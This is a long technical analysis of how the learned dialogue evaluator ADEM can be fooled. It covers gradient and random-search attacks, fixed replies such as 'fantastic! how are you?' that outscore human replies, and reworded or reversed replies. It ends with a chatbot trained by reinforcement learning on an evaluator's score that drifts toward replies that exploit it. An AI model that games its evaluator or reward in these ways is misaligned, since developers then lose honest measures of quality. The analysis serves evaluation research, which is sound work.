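The gradient directs the search to a part of the database, and the attacker then picks the best of 400 tweets. Picking the best of 400 raises the score even if the 400 are random, so the 0.87 increase does not show how much the gradient contributed. Sai and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is to score 400 random tweets for each conversation and keep the best, but their other figures allow a rough estimate.

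Assume that in any one conversation the tweets' ADEM scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.75. The expected maximum of n independent draws from a bell curve is then a known number of standard deviations above the mean. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a good approximation for this number:

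(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 470,000 draws, the formula gives 4.72 standard deviations. The best tweet in the database scored 1.18 above the mean on average, so one standard deviation should be 1.18/4.72 = 0.25. For 400 draws, the formula gives 2.97, so the best of 400 random tweets would score about 2.75 + 2.97 × 0.25 = 3.49.

By this estimate, trying many random tweets and keeping the best would have achieved most of the increase (0.74), and the gradient added the remaining 0.13. Without the gradient, an attacker would have needed about 2,300 random tweets instead of 400 to reach a score of 3.62.

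The contribution may have been small partly because the target was so far from any real tweet. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a score of 4.6 to 4.9 is seven to nine standard deviations above the mean, and a database of this size should contain no tweet more than about five above it. All the tweets available to the search were therefore far from the target, and their distances depended largely on the 49 directions that do not affect the score.

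The most doubtful assumption in this estimate is the mean of 2.75, which is the average score for the original replies, not for customer service tweets. Sai and colleagues also scored many handmade replies, both sensible and absurd, and the averages all fell between about 2.6 and 3.2. If the tweets' mean is at the bottom of that range, the best of 400 random tweets would score 3.44. If it is 3.1 or higher, the best would score at least as high as the attack's response, and the gradient would have contributed nothing.

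The estimate also assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the tweets are independent. Real scores may have more or fewer extreme values than a bell curve, which would change the ratio between the best of 400 and the best of 470,000. Customer service agents also repeat themselves often. If many of the tweets are near-duplicates, the database contains fewer independent draws than it seems to, so the true standard deviation is larger than 0.25 and random tweets would score somewhat higher than 3.49.

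Another figure in the results fits the estimate. The original replies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, which reflects differences both between conversations and between replies to the same conversation. The variances of independent sources add, so if the standard deviation between replies to the same conversation is 0.25, that between conversations should be √(0.34² − 0.25²) = 0.23. The exhaustive search used the same tweets for every conversation, so its results should vary mainly because the conversations do. Their standard deviation was 0.24. The agreement may be partly luck, but a prediction far from 0.24 would have been hard to reconcile with the search results.

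In the student's check that Ryan Lowe described on ML Retrospectives, short irrelevant replies found without any search scored 0.4 higher on ADEM than the ground truth, almost half the margin the gradient attack achieved.

If the estimate is roughly right, keeping ADEM's parameters secret would not have protected it, because a black-box attacker could get most of the same increase by trying 400 random tweets in each conversation. More attempts would help, but with quickly diminishing returns. The competition's full data had about 2.4 million turns, compared with the 470,000 the attackers used, but by the same formula its best turn would score only about 0.08 higher.

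## Why do ADEM's scores cluster, and does its formula explain the weakness?

Sai and colleagues found that ADEM gives almost everything a score near 2.75, the mean for the original human replies. The mean was 3.03 when they submitted the context itself as the reply, and 2.64 for a chatbot they had barely trained. The similar means for good and bad replies are worrying, as is the small standard deviation, which was 0.34 for the human replies. Sai and colleagues also report that 60–71% of the scores in these tests were within one standard deviation of the mean, but this isn't evidence of clustering, because a bell curve of any width has 68% of its values in that range.

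"Re-evaluating ADEM" argues that ADEM's scores cluster because its formula multiplies embeddings together, which forces the embeddings into a small region. This explanation is probably wrong, and ordinary least-squares training explains much of the clustering. The formula does have a real weakness, but it is unrelated to the clustering.

### Conicity

Their evidence about the embeddings is a measure called conicity, the average cosine similarity between each embedding and the mean of all of them:

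conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(v, v̄)

Here v is one of n embeddings and v̄ is their mean. The cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. ADEM's embeddings of 200,000 Twitter responses had a conicity of 0.59. Embeddings that pointed evenly in all directions would have a conicity close to 0, so ADEM's tend to point toward one side of the space.

But the cone is wide, since a cosine of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of 54° from the mean. If the embeddings all have the same length, the average cosine between two responses is 0.59², or 0.35, which corresponds to about 70°.

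The measure comes from Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in three parts, such as (Bill de Blasio, mayorOf, New York City). Embedding methods assign a list of numbers to each entity and each relation, and training adjusts the lists until a formula scores true facts above false ones. Let h and t be the embeddings of the two entities and k that of the relation. The simplest additive method scores a fact by

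−‖h + k − t‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of the entries' absolute values. The score is highest when adding the relation to the first entity gives the second. A simple multiplicative method instead multiplies the three lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

Σ hᵢkᵢtᵢ

Chandrahas and colleagues compared three additive methods with three multiplicative ones. The additive methods produced embeddings that pointed in all directions, while the multiplicative methods produced embeddings that lay in narrow cones. They note that the product of two embeddings grows as the embeddings become longer or better aligned, so training can push them into alignment.

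### The argument from the formula

ADEM's formula is multiplicative in this sense, since both of its terms multiply the candidate response's embedding by something else. To show that this would push the responses together, Sai and colleagues consider a fixed context and reference response, for which the score is a · r̂ plus a constant. They take two responses with scores s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is the higher, at a distance D from each other. Moving from the first toward the second by a small step Δ gives a score of

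s₁ + (Δ/D)(s₂ − s₁)

The smaller D is, the more a step of a given size seems to raise the score. Training should give different responses different scores, so they conclude that training shrinks D toward zero and all the responses end up close together.

The trouble is that s₂ − s₁ shrinks along with D. If u is the direction from the first response to the second, as a list of length 1, then

s₂ − s₁ = D(a · u)

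and the gain per unit of distance is a · u, however far apart the responses are. Take the earlier example in which a response at (x, y) scores 3 + 1.5x + y. Responses at (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.3) are 0.5 apart and score 3 and 3.9, a gain of 1.8 per unit. Moving the second response halfway toward the first, to (0.2, 0.15), lowers its score to 3.45, and the gain per unit is still 1.8. To separate the scores, training would have to make a longer or move the responses farther apart, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

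The derivation also contains a minor error, although the argument still fails when it is corrected. The last line of the derivation subtracts the constant α/β from the expression above, but s₁ and s₂ already include it. In the example, where α/β is −3, a response that scores 3 would score 6 after a step of zero.

A more basic objection is that training on the human ratings adjusts only M and N, so it cannot change ADEM's embeddings. In a knowledge graph method, by contrast, training adjusts the embeddings themselves to improve the score. ADEM's conicity was therefore set before training on the ratings began. Anyone can check this, because Lowe and colleagues link to the parameters of both the original VHRED encoder and ADEM.

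Multiplication doesn't always produce a cone, even when training can change the embeddings. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, studied a popular method for embedding words. For each pair of words that occur near each other, the method draws some random words and pushes the first word's embedding away from theirs. The resulting embeddings were in a narrow cone, and drawing more random words aligned them more strongly. GloVe, which also multiplies embeddings but draws no random words, did not produce this pattern. Chandrahas and colleagues found that the entity embeddings of multiplicative methods had higher conicity when training used more false facts. ADEM is trained on ratings, with nothing equivalent to the random words or the false facts.

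The knowledge graph comparison may also be confounded by training loss. According to Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar's *Supplementary Material*, the three additive methods all used one type of loss, and two of the three multiplicative methods used another. The third multiplicative method, HolE, used the same type as the additive methods and still produced a cone, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation.

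ADEM's cone may simply come from its recurrent network. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured conicity in LSTMs, the type of recurrent network ADEM uses, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Those models had nothing like ADEM's formula, yet their average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. These figures are not directly comparable with ADEM's 0.59 because they compare the network's states at successive words of the same text, which are probably more alike than those for separate tweets.

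### Why squared error narrows the scores

The cone would not explain the clustering even if the formula had caused it. Adding (10, 10) to every response's embedding in the example would bring the conicity close to 1, but it would raise every score by the same 25 points, leaving the differences between them unchanged. Dividing every embedding by ten would make the scores ten times closer together without changing the conicity. Mimno and Thompson did something like the reverse of the first change when they subtracted the mean from all their word embeddings. Their correlations on two tests of word similarity barely changed, going from 0.283 to 0.271 and from 0.556 to 0.575.

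A multiplicative model can spread its scores more widely, although Sai and colleagues say it cannot. Tripling every entry of M and N and adjusting α would triple the spread around the same mean. Lowe and colleagues did the equivalent when they rescaled ADEM's scores to match the human ratings.

Training doesn't choose this wider spread because it would increase the squared error. Lowe and colleagues suspected as much, and the effect is easy to calculate. If a predictor minimises squared error and training can freely stretch and shift its output, then

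standard deviation of predictions = ρ × standard deviation of ratings

where ρ is the correlation between the two. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive a closely related result for linear regression: when the true value rises by 1, the average prediction rises by only ρ². For ADEM's correlation of 0.436, that is 0.19. Responses rated 5 would on average score only 0.76 higher than responses rated 1, even on the kind of data ADEM was trained on.

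Stretching the predictions to match the spread of the human ratings would raise the mean squared error from 0.81 to 1.13 times the variance of those ratings. That is worse than giving every response the average rating, which would have an error equal to the variance. A weak evaluator trained on squared error should therefore give scores close to the average, whether or not its formula is multiplicative.

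This explanation predicts that the standard deviation of ADEM's scores should be 0.436 times that of the human ratings. Lowe and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of the human ratings, but it must be between 1.1 and 1.9, because the test set's ratings average 2.68 and 237 of the 616 are 4 or 5. The predicted standard deviation for ADEM's scores is therefore between 0.47 and 0.83. This estimate is rough, because ADEM's scores on the test set averaged only 2.04, and a true least-squares fit should come closer to the human average.

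The 0.34 that Sai and colleagues measured is lower still. The penalty on large entries of M and N probably accounts for some of the difference, since smaller entries shorten the vector a and bring the scores closer together. But its effect may be small, because the penalty is only 0.75 at the start of training, while the squared error is summed over all the rated responses, at least as the paper prints the loss.

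The change of dataset probably matters more. The human replies that Sai and colleagues tested all had average ratings of at least 4. Ratings between 4 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a perfect evaluator would also have given these replies similar scores, though between 4 and 5 rather than around 2.75. ADEM's fault is therefore that it gave bad replies much the same scores, not that its scores on this set varied little.

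Comparing the standard deviations of ADEM's scores and the human ratings on the original test set would largely settle why the scores cluster. If the scores' standard deviation is a little under 0.44 times that of the ratings, least squares and the penalty are enough to explain the clustering there. If it is far lower, something else is contributing. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio because the ratings are private, but they could run the public evaluator on new tweets of varied quality and have people rate them. That would also show how much of the narrow spread came from testing only good replies.

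The attack does not depend on the clustering of ADEM's scores. Spreading the scores over a wider range would not change their order, so every irrelevant tweet that scored higher than a human reply would still do so, by a larger margin.

### Everything between two good replies

One part of the criticism of the formula is correct. For a fixed context and reference response, the gradient is constant, so the embeddings that score above any threshold form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If two response embeddings are in this region, so is every point on the straight line between them.

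In the example, responses at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 4.45 and 4.05. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), must score 4.25, and no choice of M and N can give both responses at least 4 and the midpoint a 2. The two responses might be "Nah, let's do something active" and "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!", and the text at the midpoint might be nonsense. This is a problem for an evaluator meant to accept very different replies to the same message. Likewise, a good reply whose embedding is between those of two bad ones cannot outscore both.

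Sai and colleagues state this too broadly, applying it to the whole subspace spanned by two good responses. That subspace also contains (−0.9, −0.1), which scores only 1.55.

The harm from the half-space depends on which texts have embeddings in it. A flat boundary can separate the good from the bad among any 51 responses when each embedding has 50 numbers, barring coincidences in their positions. But a conversation has far more than 51 possible replies, and the same M and N must produce the boundary for every conversation. The half-space also has no outer limit, so an attacker can look for bad replies anywhere beyond the boundary, not only between good ones.

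### Would a non-linear formula help?

Sai and colleagues suggest that a non-linear scoring model might be better suited to dialogue. It could certainly avoid the problem with half-spaces. Suppose each embedding is a single number x, good replies are at −1 and 1, and a bad one is at 0. No linear formula can score both good replies above the bad one, but

score = 5 − 4(x² − 1)²

gives the good replies 5 and the bad one 1.

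The attacker would have slightly more work to do. The gradient is now −16x(x² − 1), which is 6 at x = 0.5 and −6 at x = −0.5, so the attacker has to recompute it after each step and may need to try several starting points. The gradient is zero at x = 0 and gives no direction there, but small steps from most other points still lead to one of the peaks.

A non-linear formula would not necessarily solve the half-space problem. An additive score of the kind used for knowledge graphs, adapted to dialogue, could measure the distance between the candidate's embedding and an ideal point calculated from the context and the reference response. The high-scoring embeddings would then form a bounded region around that point, but any embedding between two high-scoring ones would still score highly. The additive score would also make it easier to search for real text, because the tweet whose embedding is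 nearest to the ideal point would score highest.

A non-linear formula would fix the clustering only if it also predicted the ratings better, because training to minimize squared error narrows the range of any weak evaluator's predictions.

Following the gradient would lead the attacker only to good replies if all the replies near the score's peaks were good. Training would have to achieve this from the 2,872 rated responses in ADEM's training set, and a more flexible formula has more ways to fit those responses while scoring others wrongly. Attackers have found gibberish that reward models overrate, even though those models are highly non-linear.

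## What do altered responses show about grammar, relevance and the reference?

Faults in ADEM can be found without gradients. Sai and colleagues also ran perturbation tests, in which they altered good human replies by fixed rules, such as reversing the word order, and compared the scores before and after. Many of these changes moved ADEM's scores a lot, but whether a score rose or fell had little to do with whether the reply had become worse.

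The replies came from the Microsoft Research collection of highly rated Twitter exchanges. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, selected its 4,232 exchanges from about 33,000 candidates. Sai and colleagues do not say how many of these they used in the tests below, but every win rate they report is a multiple of 1/857, so they almost certainly used 857. With that many conversations, a win rate between about 47% and 53% could easily be due to chance.

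| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | Correlation with original's score | Beats the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 | – | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 25 common stopwords removed | 2.80 | 0.60 | 60% |
| All stopwords removed | 2.69 | 0.78 | 38% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 0.79 | 68% |
| Named entities removed | 2.74 | 0.98 | 11% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47% |
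| Words reversed | 2.75 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Random words repeated | 2.70 | 0.91 | 38% |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs | 2.80 | 0.52 | 57% |
| Only nouns | 2.73 | 0.29 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 0.34 | 87% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of", and named entities are names of people, places and organisations. Most tweets contain no names, so removing named entities leaves them unchanged and produces a tie. Ties do not count as wins, which probably explains the 11% for named entities.

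### Word order

Jumbling and reversing are the cleanest tests of grammar here because they change only the order of the words in the reply. Neither had much effect on the average, and the win rates of 47% and 49% are compatible with chance.

Sai and colleagues conclude that ADEM doesn't take syntax into account. That is not quite right. If word order made no difference, a reversed reply would get exactly the same score as the original, the correlation would be 1, and the reversed reply would never win. The actual correlation is 0.52. The typical size of the change follows from the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, s₁ and s₂, and their correlation ρ:

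standard deviation of the change = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

The original replies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.34 and the reversed replies' scores have one of 0.33, so reversing a reply typically changes its score by about 0.33. This is almost as much as the original replies' scores differ from one another. Jumbling a reply typically changes its score by 0.27. ADEM is sensitive to word order but does not penalise the wrong order, since scores rise about as often as they fall and the changes cancel out in the average.

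The correlation of 0.52 also overstates how much of the original score is preserved. Some conversations get higher scores than others whatever the reply. As a result, the scores for "fantastic! how are you?", used as the reply in every conversation, have a correlation of 0.34 with the scores for the original replies, even though it has nothing in common with them. The baseline is therefore about 0.34, not 0. Reversed replies are only moderately above it, and replies cut down to their nouns, at 0.29, are not above it.

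ADEM's design explains why it doesn't penalize reversed replies. Reversing a reply moves its embedding by a vector d, which changes the score by a · d, where a is the gradient for that conversation. The score would fall reliably only if reversal moved embeddings in a consistent direction and training had made the gradient point the opposite way. The encoder learned from ordinary tweets, so its training didn't determine where reversed text should go. The rated responses used to train the scoring formula contained few examples of bad grammar.

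Ratings of overall quality may also be a poor way to teach grammar. Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020), in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, had crowdworkers rate responses to everyday dialogues for appropriateness, relevance and grammatical correctness. Appropriateness had a correlation of 0.91 with relevance but only 0.37 with grammar. An evaluator that learns to predict appropriateness therefore has much to gain from recognising relevance and little from recognising grammar. (People may still care about grammar more than the 0.37 suggests. If nearly all the responses were grammatical, grammar could not explain much of the variation in the ratings.)

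Repeating words lowered the score in most cases. Sai and colleagues picked half as many words as the reply contained and repeated them, and the altered reply scored higher than the original only 38% of the time. But the average drop was just 0.05. Repetition also makes a reply longer, and ADEM's training data favored short responses, so the drop may be a penalty for length rather than repetition.

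A preference for short replies can't explain the whole table, though. Removing punctuation or the 25 common stopwords raised the average score, as that preference would predict. But removing all the stopwords, or keeping only the nouns, shortened replies further and lowered the average.

### Edits that people rated

Sai and colleagues collected human ratings for four of the edits, on 150 altered replies each. The average ratings were 4.83 for replies without punctuation, 4.6 without the 25 common stopwords, 4.2 without any stopwords, and 2.78 with only nouns, pronouns and verbs.

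ADEM ranked the first three groups of replies in the same order as people did, although its average scores for them differ by only 0.16. People rated the fourth group much worse than the others, but ADEM gave it an average of 2.80, slightly above the originals. It scored these replies higher than the originals 57% of the time, which is too often to be chance.

This is the paper's best evidence that ADEM misses damaged language, but Sai and colleagues give it little weight. They had expected the main idea of a reply to survive the edit. When the human ratings showed that it often didn't, they set no expectation for how ADEM's scores for the edited replies should correlate with its scores for the originals. The low human ratings make the test useful because they confirm that the edited replies were worse. Nobody rated the jumbled, reversed or repetitive replies. We can safely assume that most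 people would mark down a reversed sentence, but we don't know by how much.

The punctuation test shows the opposite fault, in which ADEM's score changes though readers barely notice a difference. Since 5 is the highest rating, removing punctuation can't have lowered these raters' scores by more than 0.17 on average. By the formula above, it typically moved ADEM's score by 0.31, nearly as much as reversing the whole reply. A developer who strips punctuation from a chatbot's output before scoring it would get different scores for many replies and a slightly higher average.

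The synonym test is harder to interpret. The program replaced most words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and the new version scored higher than the original 68% of the time. If this leaves the meaning and grammar intact, as Sai and colleagues assume, the score should stay about the same. But automatic substitution can easily choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and without human ratings we can't know how many of the new replies were still good.

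ADEM's scores stayed closer to the originals' when all stopwords were removed (a correlation of 0.78) than when only 25 common ones were (0.60). This is surprising, as Sai and colleagues also noticed, because the full list includes those 25 words and many others. It even includes "not", so "i did not finish my assignment" becomes "finish assignment". Sai and colleagues suggest that removing more stopwords may reduce noise. The programs used for the two edits may also have treated something else differently, such as punctuation, to which ADEM is very sensitive. Anyone who reruns the tests should check this first.

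### Relevance

ADEM gives responses that simply repeat the context an average score of 3.03, higher than the 2.75 it gives the real replies. Repeating what someone has just said is rarely a good answer, and a contestant could program a chatbot to do it without knowing ADEM's parameters or the reference response.

This result is unsurprising because, before training, the formula's first term gives higher scores to responses that are more similar to the context. Training changed M, but some of this effect may have remained, since the four sources of rated responses probably included few exact copies of the context with low ratings. ADEM's tendency to score short replies higher can't explain the result, because a two-turn context is usually longer than the reply to it.

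The reply "fantastic! how are you?" did even better, averaging 3.18 and outscoring the original human reply in 745 of the 857 conversations. This single sentence, with no search for each conversation, raised the average score by 0.43, half as much as the gradient attack did. A chatbot that always gave this reply would have a higher average ADEM score than the people whose replies it replaced, so the fault affects the ranking of whole systems as well as individual replies. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* lists fixed replies that also exploited several later evaluators in its 2022 tests.

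Under ADEM, the same reply can score well in many conversations if their gradients have a common part. The gradients vary because one term of ADEM's formula multiplies the candidate response by the context and the other multiplies it by the reference response. Suppose two conversations have the gradients (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), and scores start from 3. The average gradient is (1.5, 0), and a reply with the embedding (0.9, 0) scores 4.35 in both conversations. Twitter replies tend to have embeddings on one side of the space, as their conicity of 0.59 shows, so the reference responses probably give ADEM's gradients a common part.

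Because the score is linear, the average score of a fixed reply over many conversations is

ā · r̂ − α/β

where ā is the average gradient. Someone with the parameters could compute ā once and rank all 470,000 tweets in the database by this number to find the best fixed reply among them. Sai and colleagues do not report trying this or explain how they found their greeting, so better ones may well exist.

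They also tested two other stock replies. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65 and "I will do" averaged 2.69, both a little below the original replies. So ADEM does not give a reply a high score just for being short and generic. The same reply can still score highly in some conversations. In one that Lowe and colleagues printed, the rater gave "i will do" a 5, and ADEM's rescaled score was also 5.

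The score of a fixed reply varies a lot between conversations. The standard deviation is 0.34 for each of these two replies and 0.40 for the greeting, at least as large as for the original replies, which are all different. ADEM's score clearly depends on the conversation. As with word order, this variation doesn't show whether the score changes in the right direction. It must do so to some extent, since the version of ADEM without a reference response correlated modestly with human ratings.

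A better test of relevance would give each conversation a human reply from another conversation. The replies as a group would keep the same lengths, grammar and style, and only their fit with the conversation would change. Sai and colleagues took the idea for some of their tests from an earlier set of checks that includes this one, with the rule that a perfect evaluator should always prefer the real reply to a random one, but they do not report running it on ADEM. The result would have a simple meaning. If the replies are shuffled thoroughly, the average score of the real replies minus that of the shuffled ones equals

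Σ Cov(aᵢ, r̂ᵢ)

which is the sum, over the 50 numbers in an embedding, of the covariance between the gradient and the reply. It measures how well ADEM's preferences follow the conversation, without any contribution from its general liking for certain replies. To keep the test about relevance, each conversation would need a second good human reply, because a real reply that is identical to the reference response might get credit just for matching it.

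### A copy of the reference response

The original replies in these tests were the reference responses, so exact copies of the reference scored only 2.75 on average. BLEU would give a perfect score to any exact copy of four or more words.

Sai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented conversation in which someone asks, "do you want to watch a movie today?" and the reference response is "will it rain tonight?"

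| Reply | ADEM score |
|---|---|
| will it rain tonight ? | 2.22 |
| sure, avengers infinity war is out | 2.37 |
| tonight rain it will? | 2.37 |
| i did not finish my assignment | 2.49 |
| yes but will it rain tonight? | 2.52 |
| ? tonight rain it will | 2.70 |

The exact reference response has the lowest score, and its complete reversal has the highest. Reversing the words but leaving the question mark at the end adds 0.15. Moving the question mark to the front adds another 0.33, more than two thirds of the total increase. Its position may matter so much because the last few symbols often have the most influence on a recurrent network's final state. One invented example can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the large changes in the punctuation test.

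The formula does not guarantee a high score for a copy of the reference response. Before training, a copy has the highest reference term, rᵀN r̂, of any candidate whose embedding has the same length, but training can change this. In the first toy example, r = (1, 1) and rᵀN = (2, 0). A copy has a reference term of 2 and a total score of 3.3. A response at (1.4, 0), whose embedding has almost the same length, has a reference term of 2.8 and a total score of 3.7.

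ADEM's training did not encourage it to score copies of the reference response higher than other responses. Lowe and colleagues wanted ADEM to learn to compare two different texts, so they had crowdworkers write new responses instead of using the reference responses as candidates. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that ADEM's training data had hardly any examples in which the candidate matched the reference exactly.

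Results from a retrained ADEM support this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained the same formula on ratings of responses to everyday dialogues, and their candidates did include copies of the reference response. Of their 90 test responses, 13 were copies. Without these, the standard deviation of ADEM's scores fell from 0.51 to 0.30, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.25. If the scores varied equally among copies and other responses, the copies must have averaged about 1.2 points higher. The formula can therefore learn to reward copies when the training data contains them.

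### The swap test

Sai and colleagues end their paper with a list of requirements for an ideal evaluator, one of which is that the reference response should not influence it heavily. Their main evidence for this is a swap test. They trained a dialogue generator for only five passes through its data, expecting it to write poor replies. When ADEM scored the machine replies with the human replies as references, the average score was 2.64. When the two were swapped, the average was 2.60. They argue that the score after the swap should be 5, because a person would recognise the better reply despite the bad reference.

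The test can't support the warning, because exchanging the two texts may leave the reference term unchanged. From the formula, the score before the swap minus the score after it is

[cᵀM(r̂ − r) + rᵀ(N − Nᵀ)r̂] / β

where r̂ is the machine reply and r the human one. If N is symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when its rows and columns trade places, the second part is zero. The swap then compares only how well each reply fits the context.

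For example, let M and N be identity matrices, with c = (1, 0), a human reply at (0.5, 1), a machine reply at (0.4, 0.2), and a base score of 3. The reference term is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 whichever reply is the reference. The machine reply scores 3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.8, and the human reply scores 3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.9. The difference of 0.1 comes entirely from the context term, so it would be the same if the reference term were ten times as strong or missing.

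ADEM's matrix N was symmetric at the start of training and probably isn't exactly symmetric now. Anyone can check this in the public parameters. If N is still nearly symmetric, the swap test shows that ADEM's context term could not distinguish human replies from those of a barely trained generator. That is a failure to measure relevance, unrelated to the reference response.

Two other averages in the paper make a better comparison, because the candidate response stays the same. The human replies scored 2.75 when the reference response was also the human reply and 2.60 when it was a machine reply. The poor reference lowered their average score by 0.15, which is less than half a standard deviation, and some of that drop may come from losing an exact match. Replacing the human candidate with a machine reply while keeping the human reference lowered the average by only 0.11. By this measure,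 the quality of the reference mattered at least as much as the quality of the reply ADEM was supposed to judge.

Averages could also hide a larger influence, as they did for word order. A new reference response might raise some scores by half a point and lower others by as much. Sai and colleagues do not report a correlation or a win rate for the swap. A direct test would keep the context and the candidate response fixed, try many reference responses, and record how far each individual score moves. The formula gives the change from reference response r to r′ as

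(r′ − r)ᵀN r̂ / β

so the test would need very little computation.

Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the warning, although they tested their retrained ADEM and not the original. They scored their test responses with the reference term alone and with the context term alone. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.52 with the reference term and 0.32 with the context term, compared with 0.51 for the full model. They conclude that the reference term dominates the full model. When the 13 copies were removed, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.21 for the reference term and rose from 0.26 to 0.28 for the context term. This suggests that the reference response mainly helped ADEM to recognise copies, which a real chatbot will rarely produce. However, only 77 responses were left, so the true correlation for the reference term could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4,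 and the context term may not be better.

### Are 5 and 1 the right targets?

Sai and colleagues assign ideal scores to these simple cases without asking people to rate them. The human reply should get 5, both before and after the swap, while the repeated context and the machine reply should get 1. ADEM appears to perform very badly against these targets, but the targets are partly arbitrary.

The score of 5 for human replies is close to accurate. The collection only required an average rating of 4 from three raters, and since the researchers kept about one exchange in eight, some probably got in through lucky ratings. But a new group of raters gave the replies an average of 4.83 after their punctuation was removed, so the originals must be very good.

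The 1 for machine replies is less certain. A barely trained generator may produce either nonsense or safe phrases that fit many conversations. In the data Lowe and colleagues collected, raters preferred a neural generator's replies to real tweets that the retrieval systems had picked. Repeating the context is sometimes acceptable too, for instance when the other person has just written "good night".

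ADEM could not reach even perfect target scores, because training on squared error keeps its scores near the average. A fairer requirement is that ADEM score the better reply higher within each conversation.

We can estimate from the averages how often ADEM meets this requirement. The estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that all the standard deviations are 0.34, and that the scores of two replies to the same conversation have a correlation of 0.34, as those of the greeting and the original replies do. The human reply should then outscore the machine reply in about 61% of conversations, and the repeated context should outscore the human reply in about 76%. For the greeting, with its own standard deviation of 0.40, the same method predicts 84%, close to the actual 87%. ADEM therefore fails seriously on the repeated context under any reasonable choice of targets. Its result on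 machine replies is weak but in the right direction.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the assumed targets with measured ones. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked 15 computer science graduates how much each type of edit damages a text, from 0 to 10. After rescaling both people's scores and the evaluator's to between 0 and 1, they calculated

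(change in human score) − (change in evaluator's score)

An evaluator gets a result of 0 if it reacts to an edit as strongly as people do, even if its scores are generally too low. When replies were reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs, the human score fell by at least 1.22 points out of a possible 4, or 0.305 on the new scale, if the originals deserve at least 4. ADEM's score rose by 0.05 points, or about 0.01. Its result is therefore −0.32 or worse, because it missed a loss of quality equal to almost a third of the scale.

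The annotators judged each type of edit from examples, not every edited reply, so the method can't distinguish a harmless jumble from one that ruins the reply. The method also depends on what the annotators think they are judging. In the ADEM study, "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" was a suitable reply in most conversations. In the 2021 study, the annotators gave it a high penalty because they considered a chatbot that keeps writing such things undesirable. Both views are reasonable, but the first concerns a single reply and the second concerns a chatbot's habits, which an evaluator given only one reply at a time can't detect.

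## Do evaluators without a reference response resist better?

In most published tests, evaluators without a reference response do not resist attacks better. They can compare a candidate response only with the context, which any chatbot can repeat. Several of these evaluators scored copies of the context higher than human replies. An LLM judge did much better in a 2025 test, but its resistance depended on how the researchers turned its output into a score.

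### What random replies teach

Developers often train reference-free evaluators without human ratings. They pair each context with its real reply and with a random reply from another conversation, and train the network to tell the two apart. These examples cost almost nothing to produce, so training sets can be very large. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, trained an evaluator called DEB on about 650 million real replies from Reddit and as many random ones.

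A random reply rarely has anything to do with the conversation, so sharing words with the context is strong evidence that a reply is the true one. Training therefore rewards overlap, and it includes hardly any replies that overlap too much.

Even a perfectly trained network would have this fault. Let p(r|c) be the probability that a person answers context c with reply r, and p(r) the probability of drawing r at random from all conversations. If true and random replies are equally common in training, the best possible estimate of the probability that r is the true reply is

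p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + p(r))

Suppose people reply to a message by repeating it word for word once in 10,000 times, and a randomly drawn reply matches it once in 10 million times. The ideal score for repeating the message is then 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0000001), or 0.999. The score is high because the evaluator is trained only to tell real replies from random ones, and a copy is far more likely to be a real reply.

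In theory, the formula protects against stock replies. If "I don't know" is as common after a given context as elsewhere, its ideal score is 0.5. For any one reply, the ratio p(r|c)/p(r) averages 1 over all contexts. Since the score rises more and more slowly as the ratio grows, no reply can have an average score above 0.5. An evaluator of this type that gives one sentence a high score in every conversation has therefore learned its task badly, but an evaluator that has learned it well may still give copies a high score.

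### A chatbot rewarded with the evaluator's score

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Deriu and colleagues found both faults without looking for either in particular. They trained an existing chatbot, Blenderbot, by reinforcement learning with an evaluator's score as the reward. With a robust evaluator, this training should have improved the chatbot.

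For each context the chatbot writes a reply, the evaluator scores it, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(r|c) × A(r, c)

where π(r|c) is the chatbot's probability of writing r, and A, the advantage, is the amount by which the score beats expectations. The gradient here is that of the chatbot's own probability. The evaluator contributes only a number, so this is a black-box attack.

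Suppose the chatbot writes a sensible reply 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and the evaluator scores the sensible reply 0.6 and the odd one 0.95. The expected score is 0.635, so the advantages are −0.035 and 0.315. Each update makes the odd reply more likely, until the chatbot writes little else.

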